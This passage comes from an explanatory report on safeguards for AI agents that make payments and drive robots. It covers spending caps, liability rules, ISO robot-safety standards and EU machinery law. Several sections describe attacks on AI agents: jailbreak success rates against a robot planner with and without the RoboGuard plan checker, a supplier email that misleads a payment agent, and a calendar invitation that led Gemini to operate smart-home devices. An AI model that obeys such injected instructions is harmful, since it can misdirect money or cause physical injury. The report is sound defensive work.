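- The cap has to cover every way the agent can pay. A €50,000 limit on bank transfers doesn't limit a company card.
- All agents that use the account have to share the cap. Five agents with €50,000 each can spend €250,000 a day.
- A separate cap for each payee isn't enough. Dakota, a payments company, points out in its documentation that each new payee then brings a new budget. Ten suppliers with caps of €5,000 a day allow €50,000, and an eleventh raises the total to €55,000 without anyone changing an amount. Dakota requires an overall cap before a user can add a payee.
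- Revocation has to reach every service that accepts the agent's payments. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which promotes an alternative system, warns that removing an agent from an approved list can require a manual update at each payment processor.

The calculation also leaves out money the agent has promised but not yet paid. A software subscription at €200 a month for three years uses €200 of the daily cap but commits the firm to €7,200. The warehouse should therefore base its approval requirement on a contract's total value, not only its first payment.

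Spending limits can also miss small overpayments for months. In the tests by Louck and colleagues, sellers inflated a $349 price by 15%, to $401.35. If the warehouse agent overpaid by 15% on supplies that should cost €2,000 a week, the firm would lose €15,600 a year. The firm could catch this by having someone compare a few purchases each month with prices elsewhere.

### Who bears the loss

Lawmakers wrote today's payment rules for people, and the rules depend heavily on whether a payment was authorised.

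In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. If a consumer reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this to $500 or more. But if she gave the card or login to someone else, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent, which would make the consumer liable for its mistakes. It isn't settled whether courts would agree.

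US businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted as law, covers most business transfers. If the bank and the firm agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss. An agent that uses the firm's login would normally pass that procedure, even if a fraudulent email had misled it.

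Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which currently applies, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, although a consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. Businesses can agree to weaker protection in their contracts. A bank that sends money to the account number it was given has generally carried out the payment correctly, even if the account belongs to a fraudster.

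The warehouse would therefore probably bear the loss of the €18,400. Its clerks approved both the new account and the payment, and the bank followed the firm's instructions. The firm may have a claim against the bank if the bank failed to offer the required name check and the money went to the wrong account as a result.

Card payments are easier to reverse. Under the card networks' rules, the cardholder's bank can take money back from the merchant for fraud, missing goods or goods that don't match their description. The merchant usually bears the loss from online fraud, but if the cardholder's bank confirmed the buyer's identity during checkout, that bank usually bears it instead. These rules give much less protection to a customer whose agent bought a real product that she didn't want.

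AP2's signed records could help in such disputes by showing what each party agreed to, but they don't determine who pays, and the specification leaves dispute handling to others. AP2's project overview lists six parties that might be accountable for a wrong purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer, the payment company and the software that coordinates them. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant handles the order and payment as it would any other, and OpenAI is not the merchant of record (the business responsible for the sale).

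When an agent makes repeated purchases, the user may forget what she allowed or change her mind. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that merchants will need to know whether a later purchase still falls within the customer's original instructions. EMVCo's draft covers this situation but doesn't yet require anything of merchants.

For now, a firm should assume it will bear any loss its limits allow. It should also ask its insurer whether its fraud cover applies when an agent makes the payment, since the policy may mention only employees and outside criminals.

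## Controls on agents that move machines

The robot can injure someone, and insurance can't undo an injury the way it may repay a stolen €18,400. The robot therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the agent, so engineers give it a separate safety system.

### From a dispatch order to a moving robot

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to fetch two boxes of packing tape. Three systems take part:

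1. The language model picks the goal. It calls the dispatch tool with a shelf number, and the harness checks the call against the tool policy.
2. A conventional controller carries out the order. Its navigation software plans a route, steers around obstacles and adjusts the wheels many times a second.
3. An independent safety controller limits the movement. It takes signals directly from a laser scanner, a bumper and the emergency stop buttons, and it can slow the wheels or cut their power.

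Even if a false email leads the model to send the robot down the wrong aisle, the scanner still detects a person there and the brakes still work. This protection disappears if the agent can change the safety controller's settings, so its credentials and network connection must not give it access to them.

Some researchers are building models that turn an instruction directly into motor commands. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as further from everyday use than planners that choose among ready-made actions such as "go to" and "inspect". The safety controller matters even more when a model drives the motors itself, because no conventional controller corrects the model's steering.

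### Limits on speed, force and space

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition it replaced. The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the whole job. For example, an otherwise safe robot arm becomes dangerous if it is fitted with a knife.

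The standard offers several ways for people and robots to share a space. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but too weakly to injure them. Installers who choose power and force limiting must now measure the forces and pressures of contact.

The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I robots have moving parts of at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and move at no more than 0.25 m/s. All other robots are Class II and need more reliable safety functions.

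The warehouse's robot might have these settings, in an invented notation:

```
SAFETY CONTROLLER           (the agent cannot change these)
  top speed                 1 m/s
  person within 2 m         slow to 0.25 m/s
  person within 0.7 m       stop
  bumper pressed            stop
  forbidden zones           fire exits, edge of the loading dock
```

ISO 10218 now covers mobile platforms that carry a robot arm. A driverless cart without an arm comes under a separate standard for industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, but it needs the same kinds of limits.

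### How far the robot must stay from a person

The stopping distance in these settings comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. It gives the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and a moving part that could hurt them. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out as a sum of six terms:

```
S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r
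```

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's walk while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | 0.2 m |
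| C, Z_d and Z_r | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection, and errors in measuring both positions | 0.3 m together |
| S_p | Total | 1.4 m |

The calculation uses a common simplification, which assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed while it reacts, brakes at a constant rate, and can change its movement faster than the person can (*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2021). *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, as the value to use when no sensor measures the person's speed. For someone running at 3 m/s, the same robot would need 2.1 m.

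Now suppose the safety system relies on a language model to determine whether to stop, and the model's output takes 2 s. The person covers 3.84 m while the robot reacts and stops, and the robot travels 2 m before it starts to brake. With the same braking distance and margins, the total is about 6.3 m. Each further second of delay adds 2.6 m, the distance the person and the robot together cover in that time.

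Slowing the robot helps much more when the safety controller is fast than when it is slow. The table assumes that the robot brakes at the same rate from either speed.

| Reaction time | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Distance needed at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 4.2 m |

Most of the 4.2 m is the distance the person walks, which the robot's speed limit cannot reduce. In a narrow warehouse aisle, a robot that needed that much room would have to stop nearly every time someone came in. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives settings for a robot that reacts in 0.004 s and stops in 0.1 s. That robot needs only 0.24 m, before adding allowances for detecting the person, even though its tool can move at 5 m/s.

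The 2 s figure is also a low estimate. A safety calculation needs the longest possible reaction time, and a model on a remote server may take much longer than usual to respond or not respond at all.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the separation formulas from the technical specification into Annex L, a binding part of the standard. The example above uses the 2016 form, so an installer should take the current terms and values from Annex L. ISO 13855, a related standard for positioning light curtains and similar sensors, uses a formula with the same basic structure. The formula multiplies the person's speed by the total stopping time, then adds an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them.

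The safety distance is harder to calculate for humanoid robots because their stopping time depends on their balance and where they are in a step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from August 2026, therefore uses the longest stopping time it measured and doesn't call the resulting distance certified. It also limits the robot's route and speed, because a walking robot can approach the light curtain from the other side.

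### Stopping, restarting and losing the connection

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers protective stops, which a sensor triggers, and emergency stops, which a person triggers, usually with a red button.

An emergency stop button is a poor main defence because a person may not reach it in time. If a worker takes 1.5 s to notice the danger and press the button, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m before the button is pressed. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. In the warehouse, that person should be standing where they can see the aisle, and the agent should have no restart command.

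Losing the connection must not create a hazard either. Under the machinery law, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network fails or comes back, and the failure must not prevent it from completing a stop. Suppose the warehouse's wireless network goes down at 10:00 and a worker walks into the aisle to collect the boxes by hand. If the network returns at 10:10, the robot could carry out a queued order and start moving beside her. The harness can prevent this by making each order expire after, say, 30 seconds and requiring a new order after any interruption. These measures supplement the five-step stop for software agents described earlier, which cancels the agent's access but may reach a disconnected robot too late.

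The safe state depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but it can stop in a bad place, such as in front of a fire exit, so staff need a way to move it by hand. An arm holding a heavy box must keep its grip when the power fails. A humanoid may fall over if a safety system cuts power to its legs.

### What the standards assume about software

ISO 10218 requires evidence that each safety function will work. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the installer's handbook must give the function's purpose, inputs, outputs, response time and settings. The software must also produce checksums, short codes that show whether anyone has changed its safety settings. A program that stops a robot when a scanner detects something within 0.7 m can practically meet these requirements. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a language model, because it may give different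 answers to the same request and may change when its developer updates it.

Safety functions in Class II robots generally need Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A language model that decided once a minute whether a movement was safe would have to make less than one dangerous mistake per 60 million decisions to meet that limit. To show this with 95% confidence, a firm would need about 180 million independent tests without a failure. The comparison is rough, since the hourly figure mainly describes hardware faults, but no practical test of a language model comes close to 180 million trials.

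The standard therefore doesn't rule out using a language model to choose which shelf to visit, but it gives an installer strong reasons to keep the model out of any function that protects people.

The 2025 edition also requires robot makers and installers to assess cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not mention. They must protect the robot's control system against unauthorised access. That protection doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a misled warehouse agent sends its orders through an authorised account.

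### Harm at low speed

A robot can stay within every limit on speed and force and still do harm. It could slowly put a pallet down in front of a fire exit or leave a leaking container of solvent beside a heater. Its scanner and bumper would detect nothing wrong, because the danger depends on what the object is and where the robot puts it.

The standards cover part of this by requiring a risk assessment that includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. A careful installer would think of the fire exit, and ordinary code would then prevent the problem by enforcing the forbidden zone in the settings above. But an installer can't list every dangerous combination of object, place and time. For example, a container that is harmless on one shelf may be dangerous next to another product.

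A person could approve each unusual trip, but someone working from a desk may not be able to see the container or the heater. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to apply general safety rules to the robot's surroundings.

### Checking plans with RoboGuard

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues built, checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The operator writes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. As the robot moves, its software keeps a map of nearby places, objects and people. A second language model uses the rules and the map to write constraints that suit the situation. This model never receives the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.

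The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. In the warehouse, the process might look like this:

```
General rule    Do not put people in danger
Map             Area 7 is in front of a fire exit
Constraint      NEVER go to area 7
Robot's plan    go to area 3, pick up pallet,
                go to area 7, put down pallet
Result          plan refused
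```

Ordinary code does the final check by turning the constraints into a state machine, a chart of which actions may follow which, and tracing the plan through it step by step. If the plan satisfies the constraints, the robot can carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this step always produces a plan consistent with the constraints, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the second model wrote the right constraints.

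RoboGuard was tested in simulation with a planner running on GPT-4o. Attackers tried to make the robot cause seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Each attack method had 210 trials, covering the seven harms with ten wordings of each request and three types of surroundings.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
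| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack adapted to RoboGuard, seeing only its inputs and outputs | — | 2.5% |
| The same, also seeing its internal state and the map | — | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks, and even the best-informed attacker rarely succeeded. The adaptive tests make these results more convincing than most. But every attack came through the robot's own user. The trials don't show how RoboGuard would handle a false order in a supplier's email, or how often it would catch an honest mistake.

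In a physical trial with a wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. With only 35 requests, the attack's true success rate with RoboGuard could be as high as 8.2% at 95% confidence. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks.

When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and with more randomness in its output the rate reached 25.7%. A firm that changes this model should therefore repeat its tests.

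RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one physical test, the attacker told the robot to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map showed no people, then blocked the approach once the robot detected someone. If the robot's cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for blocking it. A laser scanner connected to the brakes can stop the robot in that case, though RoboGuard can still handle the blocked fire exit. Because each check requires a call to a language model, RoboGuard is suited to planning a trip but is too slow to replace the fast stop.

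### The ASIMOV benchmarks

RoboGuard works only if the second model recognises danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this ability, which its researchers call semantic safety. The benchmarks are named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots a short set of laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first version, notes that roboticists in 2009 said they couldn't build in those laws because "they are in English". Language models partly remove that obstacle.

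The benchmark contains questions about images and written scenarios, some of them based on real injury reports. The score is the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Google's general model Gemini 2.0 Flash and its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER performed similarly.

The researchers also generated "constitutions", written rules for robots, and had software amend them automatically. The amendments tended to make the rules more general. General rules can cover more situations but leave more to the model's interpretation. For the warehouse, "keep exits clear" is easier to enforce than "avoid creating hazards".

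*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses ASIMOV-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. One part tests whether a model can judge how severe an injury might be and what an action could lead to. These judgments are closer to the ones a robot has to make, because a wet floor and a hot pan require different precautions.

A good score is evidence that a model can recognise a danger when asked about it. The model might still not consider the danger while planning a delivery, or an attacker might persuade it to ignore the danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a layered design in which the model reasons about safety before acting and lower-level systems handle physical risks such as collisions, so safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone.

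### Buildings and industrial plant

An agent can affect the physical world without a robot. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a calendar invitation could cause Google's Gemini assistant to operate smart-home devices, including lights and a window.

Defences against prompt injection lower this risk, but the device should have its own limits too. A boiler can have a cut-out that prevents overheating whoever sends the command. An electric window is harder to protect because opening it is normal when someone is at home but dangerous when the house is empty. The smart-home system could require a resident to confirm before it opens a window or unlocks a door, but let the assistant switch lights without confirmation. ISO 10218 doesn't cover these devices. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, and ordinary windows and boilers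 aren't industrial robots.

Factories, power stations and waterworks use operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December with eight other agencies, gives advice on adding AI to these systems. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises its four principles:

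- Understand AI and the particular risks it brings to operational technology.
- Consider whether AI suits the intended use, and manage the security of the data.
- Set up governance, with continuous testing and security audits.
- Build in safety and security, including human oversight and plans for incidents.

The risks CISA names include models drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed. Drift can happen without an attacker. For example, a model that learned a pump's normal readings when the pump was new may raise false alarms as the pump wears, and staff who get used to ignoring them may miss a real fault. Regular testing against recent data can reveal drift.

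Bypassing a safety control is more dangerous because it removes the protection that should work when the AI is wrong. Many industrial plants already have a separate safety system that shuts down equipment when pressure or temperature gets too high. An operator can let an agent suggest settings within a fixed range but give it no way to change the shutdown limits. If the warehouse put its agent in charge of a cold store, the controller could reject any temperature setting outside 2°C to 6°C, and an independent alarm could call a person if the room went outside that range.

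### What EU machinery law will require

The EU's new machinery law applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The law replaces a 2006 directive and sets requirements for machines that manufacturers sell or put into service in the EU.

Several of these requirements match the controls described above. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, and the machine must record evidence of changes to its software. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for that data to be kept for a year.

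The law also has rules for autonomous mobile machines. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry group CEMA, explains that a supervisor must be able to receive alerts, and to stop and restart the machine or bring it to a safe position. The machine must travel within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, and to assess such systems when they are built into a machine. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep a language model out of the safety controller. A model that only chooses shelves has no safety function, so it probably wouldn't trigger this assessment.

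More detailed AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that would have applied the high-risk duties directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments of the same machine.

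Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change, arguing that AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did. The objection has some force because the Commission hasn't yet settled the details of the new requirements. But the change isn't the only reason for the wait until 2028, since the AI Act's high-risk duties for products now start on the same date. EUROGIP says the machinery law's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

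A firm that adds an agent to a robot it already owns should also check whether this counts as a "substantial modification". Under the machinery law, this is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Letting the agent choose among shelves on the robot's existing routes probably wouldn't qualify, but letting it steer the robot or raise its top speed might.
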